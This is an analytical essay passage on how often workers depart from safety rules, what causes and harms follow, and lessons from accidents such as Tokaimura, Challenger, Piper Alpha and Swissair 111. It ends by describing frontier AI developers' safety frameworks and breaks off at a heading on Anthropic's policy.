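The best counts come from hospitals where nurses use barcodes to give out medicines. The nurse scans the codes on the package and the patient's wristband, and the software checks that the patient, medicine, dose, route and time are right. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers watched medicine rounds in four Dutch general hospitals while disguising what they were looking for. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports that they saw workarounds in 66% of administrations. A follow-up analysis of the same project, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, reports workarounds in 62.7% of 5,793 administrations by 272 nurses.

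For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) observed and interviewed staff who used similar systems and examined the computer's record of overridden warnings. They identified 15 types of workaround. According to Today's Hospitalist's *study finds big gaps in barcode safety*, their data covered five hospitals and nearly 308,000 administrations, and nurses overrode warnings for 10.3% of medicines.

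This is much lower than the Dutch figure, probably partly because a computer record misses any workaround that still produces a correct scan. Some nurses attached patients' identification barcodes to the computer cart and scanned them there. The record would then show a correct scan, although nobody had checked who was in the bed.

Surveys find that rule-breaking is common on oil and gas installations too. *Bending The Rules*, by Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, describes research among Shell's offshore workers in the North Sea. One survey asked workers whether they had recently broken rules and how they felt about doing so. Hudson and colleagues call the people who dislike breaking rules "sheep" and those who don't mind "wolves".

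| | Had not recently broken rules | Had recently broken rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 22.5% | 14.1% |
| Wolves | 33.8% | 29.6% |

Of the workers surveyed, 43.7% admitted to breaking rules recently. Hudson and colleagues add the "wolves" who hadn't yet broken rules but seemed willing to, and conclude that 78% either have broken rules or will have no problem doing so. The 43.7% is the more solid number, because the rest of the 78% is a guess about future behavior.

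Other studies describe departures in more detail but can't show how often they happen. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues asked 12 people in a 55-member Dutch air force squadron what made their jobs difficult and how they dealt with it. The answers included 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted, and in 22 of these, people had settled on a routine that nobody had designed into the rules. Twelve of these routines broke a rule, and people outside the squadron could not see seven of those twelve. The researchers had picked this squadron because it seemed good at such ingenuity, so other squadrons may have fewer of these routines.

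*Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007) is a study of the road maintenance crews of a large British infrastructure company. Iszatt-White interviewed managers and supervisors, attended safety training, rode in the crews' vehicles and talked to the men over lunch. She gives no totals, but the rule-breaking she describes is mundane. Drivers leaving a depot pretended to fasten their seat belts as they approached the security check. Electricians had to work in pairs so that one could stand guard on the ground, but a safety adviser suspected that the guard usually sat in the vehicle and read the paper. The men probably broke fewer rules than usual while Iszatt-White was there. They called her a "young lady" and apologised when they swore, and a safety officer or supervisor had to accompany her on motorways.

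### How far badly designed rules are to blame

Koppel and colleagues traced nurses' workarounds of barcode systems to 31 causes, including missing or unreadable barcodes, packages with several barcodes, and having to wake a patient to scan the wristband before giving medicine through a drip. They advised hospitals to make the prescribed method easier than the alternatives. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, lists materials, system design and the working environment only as obstacles.

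Even here, design explains only part of the workarounds. In the Dutch follow-up analysis, the odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 6 and 10 p.m. as in the morning (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.1). If half of morning medication administrations involved a workaround, about 78% of evening ones would. The hospitals presumably used the same barcodes and software all day, so something about evening work, such as how many nurses are on duty, probably makes the difference.

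The road crews' trouble with hard hats came from a bad rule, not from the schedule. The company required hard hats on all its road sites, although little can fall on anyone's head on an open motorway. Some men had to run across three lanes of traffic carrying signs, and a bouncing hat put them in more danger. The company eventually granted exemptions, but the men were still complaining about the rule when Iszatt-White met them.

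The other rule limited how long a man could use vibrating tools in a day, because too much vibration causes "white finger", a painful and disabling condition of the hands. The men were supposed to record their exposure, but they estimated it at the end of the day instead, which let them go over the limit to finish a job. Managers knowingly ignored this, because enforcing the limit would have meant rescheduling work or reorganising the gangs. The rule was sound, but the company had planned more drilling and sawing than its crews could do within the limit.

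Hudson and colleagues tried to measure such causes in a survey of 182 offshore operators and supervisors. Four things predicted most of the rule-breaking:

- expecting to have to bend the rules to get the work done;
- feeling experienced enough to do the job without following the procedures closely;
- seeing opportunities for short cuts or better methods;
- poor planning, which left people solving problems as they arose.

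The four predictors together accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking between workers. Hudson and colleagues say that most predictions of behaviour account for 20–30%. A rival model, in which people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, accounted for 20%. Adding it to the four predictors raised the total by five percentage points.

These results are less impressive than they look. People who often bend the rules will expect to bend them again, so one of the predictors is almost a description of the behaviour itself. The survey also can't show that supervision is unimportant. Hudson and colleagues explain that Shell's North Sea companies had already largely solved their supervision problems, and a factor that hardly varies between workers can't explain much of the difference between them. If every driver in a country wore a seat belt, belts would explain none of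 the difference between the drivers who die in crashes and those who survive. Hudson and colleagues are right that extra policing would have achieved little on those installations, but that conclusion doesn't extend to a firm with almost no supervision.

The same caution applies to the survey's finding that workers' opinions of the procedures did not predict rule-breaking well. The procedures were already good, and people who routinely ignore a rule may stop noticing that they are breaking it. So the survey doesn't show how many departures are due to badly written rules. It does suggest that planning, which managers are in charge of, matters.

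The survey of sheep and wolves also gives some reason to doubt that attitudes are the main cause, since many workers who dislike breaking rules apparently do so anyway. Of the sheep, 38% had recently broken rules, against 47% of the wolves. Chance alone could easily produce that gap in a survey of 100 people.

Pharmacists and their assistants gave a wide range of reasons for departing from procedures. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* (Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2018) reports interviews with 24 community pharmacy workers in north-west England and north Wales, and sorts the 31 violations they described into four types.

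| Type of violation | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine: a short cut that people take regularly | 14 | Dispensing from prescriptions that a local doctor's practice had not signed |
| Situational: a response to failings in the organisation | 8 | Skipping steps in the accuracy check because too few staff were on duty |
| Exceptional: a response to rare or urgent circumstances | 5 | Giving out-of-date controlled drugs to a dying patient who needed them urgently |
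| Optimising: an attempt to improve on a rule that seems too restrictive | 4 | Repeatedly selling one customer a medicine meant for short-term use |

Only about a quarter of these are clear cases of an organisation making its own rules impractical. The share may be higher, since some of the routine shortcuts could have started that way. A locum pharmacist, who moved from shop to shop, said that nobody could read a whole folder of procedures in five minutes, and so worked the way the local staff did. But some people broke rules to keep regular customers happy or fit in with colleagues, and better-written procedures would not necessarily have stopped them.

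Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues suggest that organisations resolve conflicts between goals more effectively if they adopt the bottom-up model of rules, either alone or together with the top-down one. Their evidence is that the squadron's official way of working nearly always matched the top-down model, while the routines people invented for themselves matched the bottom-up one. This is close to circular, since local routines were bound to look bottom-up when the study counted something as a local routine only if nobody had designed it into the rules. They studied one squadron and did not compare it with any organisation that manages its rules differently.

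### Whether the departures do harm

The most direct evidence on harm comes from the Dutch hospital study, in which Van der Veen and colleagues found that nurses made more errors in giving medicines when they used workarounds. The study was observational, so the workarounds may not have caused all of these errors. For example, a busy nurse whose patient has many medicines and a torn wristband has more reason to work around the scanner and is also more likely to make a mistake. Most medication errors also do no lasting damage. Still, the barcode system exists to catch wrong medicines, and it would be surprising if avoiding it made no difference.

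Hudson and colleagues cite a survey of 1,656 drivers with similar results. Drivers who reported more deliberate violations had more accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and exposure to traffic. Drivers who reported more lapses, such as trying to pull away in third gear, did not. Hudson and colleagues explain the danger of violations with the formula "Violation + Error = Death/Doom/Disaster". Somebody who skips an electrical isolation is assuming that nobody else will switch on the power by mistake. Such assumptions are usually correct, so most violations do no harm and people repeat them. Among airline crews, deliberate non-compliance makes up 45% of all errors and violations, but only 6% of it affects the flight.

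Several findings that seem to show harmless departures are weak for a different reason. People had little incentive to report harm. In the study by Jones and colleagues, no pharmacy worker described a violation that had hurt a patient and that the pharmacy did not already know about. The researchers had told the workers before the interviews that they would report any such case to the worker's line manager. This was right for patients, but it means the workers' silence is almost no evidence that their violations were harmless.

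Official records have the same problem. One pharmacist's area manager gave instructions not to report that a patient had been supplied with a controlled drug by mistake, because the patient was unharmed and the report would involve a lot of paperwork. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a research review, mentions a study of nurses who avoided having to report errors by redefining what counted as an error.

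The researchers used people's descriptions to judge how the air force squadron's 22 home-made routines affected risk. They rated four as safer than the official way and four as slightly riskier. Three of the four riskier ones broke a rule, whereas by the paper's main count three of the four safer ones did not. The safer ones included a briefing that one member wrote to explain the rules on using force, because colleagues who were unsure of them had become too cautious. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they are what a critic of the New View would expect. More worryingly, Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues found only one routine that anybody had tested for new risks, and only one that the squadron had shared with other units. The top-down approach encouraged people to hide their routines, so others could not check or copy them.

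Some departures clearly help. Pharmacists lent a few days' medicine to regular patients who were waiting for a repeat prescription, and some risked their careers to get drugs to dying patients when the paperwork was defective. Other staff in the same study put speed first. A dispenser added water to a child's antibiotic without measuring it properly because the shop was crowded and the mother was upset, and later called this a mistake. Both kinds of departure came from people who thought they were helping the patient, so good intentions are not enough to tell safe departures from dangerous ones.

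One pharmacist interviewed by Jones and colleagues responded to the pressure differently. After giving a patient the wrong strength of a diabetes medicine while customers were reaching over to pick things up, the pharmacist decided the shop was unsafe and closed it. The area manager was supportive, and a second pharmacist arrived from another branch within two hours. The pharmacist said that "it took us shutting the shop to get that help". As long as staff coped by skipping checks, the company had no reason to send anyone. This is a drawback of the adaptability that Hollnagel and colleagues admire, since people who cope well with a shortage also hide it from those who could end it.

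### Risks that workers can and cannot see

Jones and colleagues report Hollnagel's answer to the worry about harm, which is that people would abandon a habit if they judged that it significantly and consistently increased the risk. This is plausible where the harm is quick and obvious. One of the road company's managers said that a man who gets grit in his eye will wear his goggles next time, but that a man using a jackhammer doesn't know what it is doing to his hearing until he is deaf.

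Iszatt-White calls such risks "invisible" because the harm comes years after exposure, if at all. When she asked the men about vibration, they regularly told her they had done the job for 20 years without trouble. Nearly everyone knew somebody with white finger, but this did not change how they worked.

A foreman called Martin was the only trained chainsaw operator on a tree-clearing contract that had fallen behind, and he brought it back on schedule by sawing for far longer than the rules allowed. Nobody told him to, but his managers kept congratulating him on catching up, even though that much work would have needed "a coach load of saw operatives". He developed white finger. He said he didn't blame the company, because he had known the limit and wanted to keep his crew working, and he later pushed for more men to be trained on the saw. Anyone who judged his overtime by its results during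 the contract would have called it a success.

Iszatt-White contrasts invisible risks with "uncontrollable" ones, which rules alone can't prevent. One crew had closed a motorway lane exactly as the regulations required when a driver had a heart attack, went through the cones and killed two people. Workers need to stay alert to dangers like this as well as follow the rules. She argues that when risks are invisible, workers may have to trust the rule over their own judgement, since their experience will mislead them.

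This distinction is more useful than asking whether workers in general should adapt, but it doesn't settle cases where a job involves both kinds of risk. Ear defenders protect a worker from gradual hearing loss, but they also stop him hearing lorries. Iszatt-White watched two men who handled this well while mending potholes on a busy road. One wore ear defenders and cut the road surface with a power saw, while the other directed the traffic and grabbed his arm when a lorry needed to pass. They followed the rule about hearing protection and used their own judgement about the traffic. Their arrangement depends on the second man being there, as does the rule that electricians must work in pairs, even if that rule seems pointless on a quiet day.

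Hartley, Dainty and colleagues are more optimistic about workers' judgement in *The fog of work*. They held 30 interviews, focus groups and similar meetings in each of three industries (healthcare, construction and logistics), and an ethnographer spent 25 days in each organisation. They found that workers combined formal rules with experience and with what colleagues had taught them, and concluded that adapting a rule does not necessarily make work less safe. For example, workers ask for help with a heavy object if a colleague is nearby, but not if he is busy or some distance away. Lifting alone saves time, and any single lift will probably be fine. But back injuries can also build up over years, and 25 days of observation would not reveal them.

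### How compliance fades

René Amalberti, a French safety researcher, builds on Rasmussen's picture of work moving towards the edge of safety in his theory of how departures grow. A new safety rule restricts what people may do and therefore how much they can get done. The managers who imposed the rule soon ask for better performance, and people provide it by cutting corners. Well-designed systems have wide safety margins, so nothing goes wrong at first. Practice then drifts as colleagues copy the short cut and managers come to rely on it. If nobody notices this "migration", it can spread from rules that hardly matter to rules that do. Martin's chainsaw work fits the early steps closely, since the managers responsible for the vibration limit also praised him for exceeding it.

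Doctors at Percy, a French military teaching hospital, tested part of the theory. In 2004 the chief anaesthetist introduced a rule that whoever visited a patient the day before surgery must write down the planned drugs and how to keep the airway open, because a different anaesthetist might be on duty the next day. All the staff agreed to it. Two of the anaesthetists then checked 717 patients' records over the following year without telling their colleagues, who got no reminders or feedback.

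Before the rule, the records contained an average of 62% of the required items, since national guidelines already asked for a plan. The figure rose to 78% just after the rule was introduced and had barely changed six months later, but by twelve months it had fallen almost to 62%. A six-month trial at Percy would therefore have made the rule look effective. The timing of the decline is relevant to the German bakery trial, which lasted ten months.

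When the two anaesthetists revealed what they had been doing, their colleagues explained why they had stopped following the rule. On Sundays one doctor had to see all of Monday's patients and deal with emergencies, and the rule seemed irrelevant in urgent cases. One senior doctor had never seen the point of it. Another had complied at first and then stopped, and the investigators thought others had followed his example. Only one of the four doctors whose records the investigators analysed individually kept complying. Compliance was better throughout for the first operation of the day, which was usually the most complex, so the staff were saving effort where they thought it mattered least.

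Both sides of the debate can use these results. Critics of the New View can point out that well-trained, conscientious staff let a rule lapse within a year when nobody reminded them of it. Supporters can reply that the rule was unimportant, and the investigators largely agreed. They thought it might be better not to introduce a rule that staff don't regard as a priority, because "nice-to-follow" rules make a system clumsy and teach people to ignore rules.

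The study provides good evidence that compliance fades and some evidence that people copy their seniors. It doesn't show practice migrating towards danger. The anaesthetists drifted back to their old way of working, which was not obviously unsafe, and the investigators linked none of the recorded adverse events to the lapsed rule. The investigators tracked only one rule, so they could not test whether declining compliance with it weakened compliance with any of the important ones.

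### The skippers at sea

Amalberti's research is also the source of the fishing evidence that Cooper uses against the New View. Cooper takes his one-in-100 estimate from a 2005 paper by Amalberti and colleagues, and his account of the skippers from a 2008 study by Morel, Amalberti and Chauvin. He calls the skippers' behaviour "pure RE [resilience engineering] philosophy in action".

That is unfair to resilience engineering, at least as Provan and colleagues describe it. They want production to give way to safety, and a skipper who won't stop fishing puts production first. He better illustrates Amalberti's theory of migration, because the price of fish pushes him towards the limits of safe operation and nobody on board has the authority to oppose him.

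Cooper cites a 2014 study by Jensen and colleagues for the halving of fatal incident rates, but his one sentence on it gives no country, dates or number of deaths. Without the number of deaths, readers can't judge whether chance could explain the fall. If a small fleet had ten deaths in the five years before a reform and five in the five years after it, chance would split the 15 deaths at least that favourably about 15% of the time, even if the reform had done nothing. If deaths had fallen from 200 to 100, chance would be very unlikely to explain the fall.

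Cooper also doesn't say what the formal safety structures were. They could have been survival suits, stronger hulls, compulsory training or a ban on sailing in certain weather. Only the ban would take a decision away from the skipper and so bear directly on whether front-line workers should be free to adapt. If survival suits and better boats saved most of the lives, the halving would mainly support Leveson's preference for designing hazards out.

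## Accidents where rules were broken and accidents where rules were followed

Studies of ordinary work rarely include a disaster, so both sides also argue from a handful of famous accidents. Critics of the New View cite cases in which sensible people gradually stopped following a rule, while its supporters cite cases in which people died following instructions. Some of these accidents support the lessons usually drawn from them much better than others do.

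### Practical drift over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, the pilots of two American F-15 fighters mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of the American radar plane controlling the air traffic had spoken to the helicopter pilots earlier that morning.

Three written rules should have prevented the accident. No allied aircraft was to enter the zone until fighters had searched it for hostile ones, but the helicopters went in first. Aircraft entering the zone also had to switch to its radio frequency and set their transponders to its identification code, but the helicopters kept using the frequency and code for traffic outside it. The fighter pilots therefore expected no friendly aircraft, could not hear the helicopters on the radio and got no reliable answer to their electronic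 queries.

These departures from the rules were not new. The helicopter unit carried officials to distant Kurdish towns, and leaving early gave it more time there. Its crews understood that the rule about waiting did not apply to them. The controllers usually left helicopters on the outside frequency because handing them over achieved little when they flew low, landed often and kept dropping out of contact. Apparently nobody had told the helicopter crews that the code changed at the border. People on the radar planes had seen the helicopters fly this way before, but the fighter pilots believed they were the first aircraft to enter that day.

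Scott Snook, an army officer who studied the shootdown in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), called the process "practical drift", the slow uncoupling of local practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for the rare moments when one unit's safety depends on what another is doing. On most days it doesn't, so each unit adapts the rules to its own work and nothing goes wrong. When the units do depend on each other, each expects the others to follow the written rules. Dekker, who draws on Snook, adds that people in such a unit are still complying, but with their colleagues' current practice and with goals the organisation cares about.

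The helicopters' early start would have been harmless if the fighter pilots had known about it. Commanders could probably have prevented the shootdown either by enforcing the rule or by rewriting it to let helicopters in early and telling everybody. The danger arose because practice changed in one unit while another still relied on the written rule. This is a good argument for the cycle Hale and Borys proposed, in which somebody has to look for exceptions and either enforce the rule or change it for everyone.

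### Buckets at Tokaimura

In 1999 three workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, set off a nuclear chain reaction in a tank. Mascini (2003), in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, reports the usual conclusion that the accident would not have happened if the staff had moved the uranium through pipes, as the rules required, instead of pouring it from a bucket. This is true, but the use of the bucket only partly explains the accident.

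The workers were making a uranium solution for an experimental reactor. Under the plant's licence, they should have dissolved uranium powder in one vessel and piped the solution into a tall, narrow column, then into a wide precipitation tank, with no more than 2.4 kg of uranium in the tank at a time. The column's shape and the weight limit were meant to prevent criticality, the point at which a chain reaction keeps itself going. A splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a narrow column, enough neutrons escape through the sides to stop the reaction, but in a wide tank more stay inside.

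Practice left the licence in stages:

1. Workers began dissolving the powder in steel buckets, which was quicker than using the proper vessel.
2. In the mid-1990s the company wrote the buckets into its own manual without asking the regulator.
3. In September 1999 the workers found the narrow column awkward to use and poured the solution from the buckets straight into the precipitation tank.

By the seventh batch the tank held about 16 kg of uranium, nearly seven times the limit. The reaction continued for about 20 hours, and two of the three workers died of radiation injuries.

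The company's managers knew about the buckets, since their manual prescribed them, but the regulator did not. The workers had little training in criticality, so they could not have known why the column was so inconveniently thin. To them, skipping it must have looked much like skipping the dissolving vessel, which had saved time for years without doing any harm. A single batch in a bucket was too small to be dangerous. Like the nurses' two changes to the medicine round, the two shortcuts broke the same set of instructions, but only skipping the column removed a safeguard.

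Tokaimura is the strongest of these cases for hard limits. The physics was well understood, but workers could not see the danger or learn from shop-floor experience where the limit lay. The accident also supports Leveson's preference for design over rules, because the column's shape made it safe, while the tank was safe only as long as people counted the batches.

In British railway yards, the work sometimes forced people to break the rules. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (Reason, 2008) describes a rule that forbade shunters, who join wagons into trains, to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Some couplings were too short to connect except at the moment the wagons met and squeezed the buffers, so the shunter had to be standing between them. Reason says that people often begin such violations out of necessity, then find them easier and continue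 out of habit. In the last years of British Rail, which ended in 1994, several shunters a year seem to have died between the buffers. Reason doesn't give the number, only that it was unacceptable.

Reason also explains how the rules that pile up after accidents create such traps. Most of them forbid something, so the range of permitted actions shrinks over the years, while the actions the job requires may stay the same. Eventually the rules forbid some of the necessary actions. Longer couplings would have helped the shunters more than either stricter supervision or more freedom.

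### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The joint was designed so that hot gas would never reach the rings. But engineers found a damaged ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal. They classed the damage as an acceptable risk, and as more flights came back safely with damaged rings, they came to expect it. Accepting the damage let flights continue while they worked on a better joint.

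The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 study of the Challenger launch decision. It is a form of drift. As Dekker describes it, each time people depart a little further from the original rule and succeed, that departure becomes the new norm. Overconfidence after success, which worries Leveson, drives this drift.

However, engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor openly recorded the damage, analysed it and approved each flight through formal reviews. Most people had assumed that rule-breaking to save money caused the disaster, but Mascini reports Vaughan's conclusion that people caused it by conforming to their organisation's culture. Part of that culture was an insistence on scientific proof. On the evening before the launch, the contractor's engineers warned that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing, but they could not prove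 it, and their managers eventually approved the launch.

*Challenger* is an odd example to use against the New View, because the drift happened within the approved procedures, with signatures at every stage. Stricter compliance with those procedures would not have stopped it. The people who signed needed a limit that successful flights could not loosen, such as a rule against flying with a damaged seal until someone understands why it is damaged.

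### Waiting on Piper Alpha

Reason's chapter classifies the ways people can treat a rule, depending on whether it suits the situation. He calls following an unsuitable rule "mistaken compliance", or "mispliance", and departing from one a "correct violation". He illustrates both with the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, which killed 167 people in July 1988. The emergency procedure required the crew to gather in the galley area of the accommodation block, near the top of the platform. The area was directly in the path of a fireball that erupted more than an hour after the first explosion, and most of the people who obeyed died. Some divers went down to the bottom of the platform instead and escaped by rope and ladder to a rescue boat.

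The example is fair. The instruction depended on helicopters coming for the crew, but smoke made it impossible for them to land. Once that was clear, staying put no longer served a purpose, yet nobody in charge told people to get out.

It is weaker as an argument for leaving such decisions to individuals. Reason doesn't say how many people stayed or left, or how many of those who tried another way out were killed. Divers also work close to the water and presumably knew the lower levels better than a cook would. In most platform fires, gathering in one place lets the person in charge count the crew and keeps them away from the flames. Reason has the impression that even the best troubleshooters get it right only about half the time. A better procedure would have named a second way out and stated when to use it.

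Rule-breaking also played a part in how the fire began. The night shift started a pump without knowing that maintenance workers had removed its safety valve, and gas leaked from where the valve had been. The platform had a permit system to prevent this, but Lord Cullen's inquiry found that staff had long neglected parts of it, including the handover of permits between shifts. People who cite the divers seldom mention the pump. The crew had drifted from one sound procedure and kept to another that no longer made sense, so a generally strict or relaxed attitude to rules would have helped with only one of them.

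Dekker uses an older example, the Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949 in the United States. He writes that the firefighters who died were the ones who followed the rule to carry their tools everywhere. But their foreman had ordered them to drop the heavy tools as the fire closed in, so it is hard to say whether a man who kept his saw was following a rule too strictly or ignoring one.

### What would have saved Swissair 111

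The crash of Swissair 111 near Halifax in 1998 is Dekker's main example of the double bind. He based his description of a captain absorbed in checklists on a newspaper article. He could not use the official report because a journal accepted his paper in January 2003, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada did not authorise the report's release until 27 March.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* reconstructs the flight from its recorders, radio traffic and wreckage. The times below are in minutes and seconds from the first unusual smell in the cockpit.

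| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The pilots notice the smell |
| 3:37 | They make an urgency call, report smoke and ask to divert |
| 4:58 | They choose Halifax |
| 10:16 | They decide to dump fuel |
| 11:55 | The co-pilot asks whether the captain is in the checklist for air conditioning smoke, and he says he is |
| 13:07 | The captain turns off the cabin's electrical supply, the first item on a different checklist, for smoke of unknown origin |
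| 13:31 | The autopilot disconnects, the first of a rapid series of failures |
| 14:04 | The pilots declare an emergency |
| 15:03 | The flight recorders stop |
| About 16:20 | The earliest possible landing, if the pilots had begun a perfect emergency descent at the urgency call |
| 20:40 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The board calculated the earliest possible landing time by assuming that nothing on the aircraft had failed, but failures began nearly three minutes before that time, and smoke and heat were soon filling the cockpit. The board concluded that the pilots could not have kept control long enough to land safely, even if they had begun an emergency descent at the urgency call. Fire had also disabled the slats, which let an aircraft fly slowly enough to land, and possibly the automatic brakes, so the aircraft could not have stopped on the runway. Deciding sooner would probably have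 gained little, because the aircraft was already flying roughly towards Halifax at more than eight nautical miles a minute, and the urgency call happened to come at the ideal moment to start descending.

So departing from the checklist would not have saved the aircraft. The pilots also relied on checklists much less than in the standard story. The board found no sign that they began one immediately, and the first checklist action it could identify came 13 minutes after they noticed the smell. The captain did tell the co-pilot not to descend too fast, but the board thinks he was probably referring to the airspeed. The pilots agreed to descend quickly in case the smoke got thicker, and to dump fuel. Later the captain told the co-pilot to fly as he thought best.

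The crew took their time because they thought the smoke came from the air conditioning, which pilots considered a minor problem. The fire was above the ceiling, where the aircraft had no smoke detectors, and the industry had not trained crews to expect a fire there. Given what the pilots knew, a hurried night landing at an unfamiliar airport, with the cabin crew still serving meals, seemed riskier. A crew with complete freedom to adapt would have had no reason to act differently.

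The checklist did have serious faults, though Dekker could not have known about all of them. It typically took 20 to 30 minutes to complete, about as long as the whole emergency or longer, and landing was the last item. The first item turned off fans that drew air towards the back of the aircraft. The airflow above the ceiling then reversed and carried hot gases towards the cockpit, and the autopilot disconnected 24 seconds later. Following the checklist may have hastened the final stage. This is better evidence that a procedure can do harm than anything in the newspaper's account, although the board's calculations show that the aircraft could no longer have been saved by then.

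The board mostly recommended better designs and better rules. It called the flammable materials above the ceiling the most significant deficiency. Those materials had met the regulations, so in one sense this was an accident in which the rules were followed, though by manufacturers and regulators rather than pilots. The board also wanted crews to have a plan for aggressively finding the source of any smoke and preparing to land at once. That procedure is stricter than the one the pilots had, because it no longer lets them decide that the smoke is harmless.

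The report's material on maintenance could support both sides of the wider dispute. Swissair's maintenance company concluded after the crash that its quality system had depended too heavily on individual workers' judgement, but Swiss government auditors tended to check whether the system had all its required parts instead of whether it worked. The board did not find that either weakness had caused the fire.

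### What an accident report can show

An accident report can establish the steps by which ordinary actions led to a disaster, and one case is enough to prove that this can happen. The Tokaimura workers' last shortcut shows how a company can lose a safeguard whose purpose nobody remembers. No survey of shortcuts would have shown this as clearly.

Sometimes investigators can also establish what would have happened otherwise. This is easiest when each step follows physically from the last. A tank with 2.4 kg of uranium in it would not have gone critical, and the Canadian board could work out how long a descent takes. It is harder with human decisions. Nobody can calculate whether the F-15 pilots would have held their fire if they had heard the helicopters on the radio, although it seems very likely. Claims that a different attitude to rules would have prevented an accident are common in the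 literature on procedures, and they are the hardest to check.

Hindsight makes these claims look stronger than they are. Mascini quotes the sociologist Barry Turner, who complained in 1976 that official inquiries deal with the problem "as it was later revealed", not as people faced it at the time. Reason's categories have the same weakness. He says that an action is correct if it rests on an accurate perception of the danger, but he admits that in military history actions are usually judged by their outcome. Admiral Nelson ignored an order to withdraw at the Battle of Copenhagen and became a hero because he won. If the fire on Piper Alpha had spread downwards first, the divers would probably be the standard example of why people should go to their muster point.

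Accident reports can even be wrong about what the rules were. Reason, like many writers, describes the operators at Chernobyl as committing one violation after another before the reactor exploded in 1986. An international advisory group first reported that the operators had broken a ban on running the reactor for long at low power. In 1992 it corrected itself, because no such ban had existed, and put much more of the blame on the reactor's design.

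Mascini studied rule-breaking at a Dutch coke factory by asking workers for their reasons, to avoid judging them by results. One mechanic had moved his hoses and extinguishers away from an oven where there was a danger of gas and fire when he remembered that he still had to grind two bolts there. Fetching the equipment back would have taken half an hour, so he asked a colleague to keep watch and ground the bolts without it. Nothing went wrong. If the gas had caught fire, any report would have listed the missing extinguishers as a cause and described the mechanic as reckless. Mascini blames people who knowingly take a risk that they were free to avoid, whatever the result. By that standard the mechanic was at fault even though nobody was hurt, and the Tokaimura workers, who did not understand the risk, were mostly not at fault.

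The greatest limitation, which Dekker raised about pilots' deviations, is that investigators examine only failures, so they can't tell how often the same deviation did no harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they find a skipped step in 90 of 100 accidents. The step is probably important if crews skip it on 60% of uneventful flights, but it may be useless if they skip it on 90%. The accident reports would be identical in both cases, so managers could distinguish them only by observing normal flights, as Hollnagel and colleagues want them to do.

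Studying only successes has the opposite fault. Mascini points out that researchers who praise "high reliability organisations" choose ones that have had no major accidents and credit their policies for this, without comparing them with organisations that lack those policies. Nuclear weapons complexes have also avoided a major accident, although they lack some of the recommended features. This weakens Dekker's argument from aircraft carriers, which may have been safe because of their informal methods or despite them.

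*Challenger* shows how much it can matter to study uneventful operations as well as failures. On the night before the launch, the engineers who feared the cold looked at the flights on which O-rings had been damaged. Some had launched in cool weather and some in warm, so temperature did not seem to make much difference. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four of the flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. NASA's records of the uneventful flights probably contained the best evidence that the engineers could have offered that night.

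## What frontier AI developers have written, changed and missed

The people who approved *Challenger*'s flights needed a limit that would not loosen after successful flights. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have tried to write such limits for themselves before any disaster happens. They publish these limits, usually with dates and version numbers, so outsiders can follow the changes.

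### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine define capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

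Most frameworks work in four steps, and OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks, which it applied in August 2026, shows all of them.

1. **The capability threshold.** According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when somebody gives it only a general goal.
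2. **The evaluation.** Staff run tests that stand in for the dangerous capability. As OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains, a weak result can help to rule the capability out, but a strong one doesn't prove that the model has it. Staff therefore also consult experts and judge the evidence as a whole.
3. **The required safeguard.** A model at the lower level, High, needs strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards against severe harm even while OpenAI is still developing it.
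4. **The decision.** An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. The next day it announced this and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had set the rule in April 2025, about sixteen months before acting on it. Treating uncertainty as a reason to act is probably the procedure's best feature.

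However, judging whether an AI model has crossed a threshold is much harder than reading a gauge at a fuel depot. OpenAI's staff have to decide whether a model can attack "many" critical systems, and two honest experts could disagree about that after seeing the same test results. Better prompting or tools may also bring out abilities that the tests missed.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

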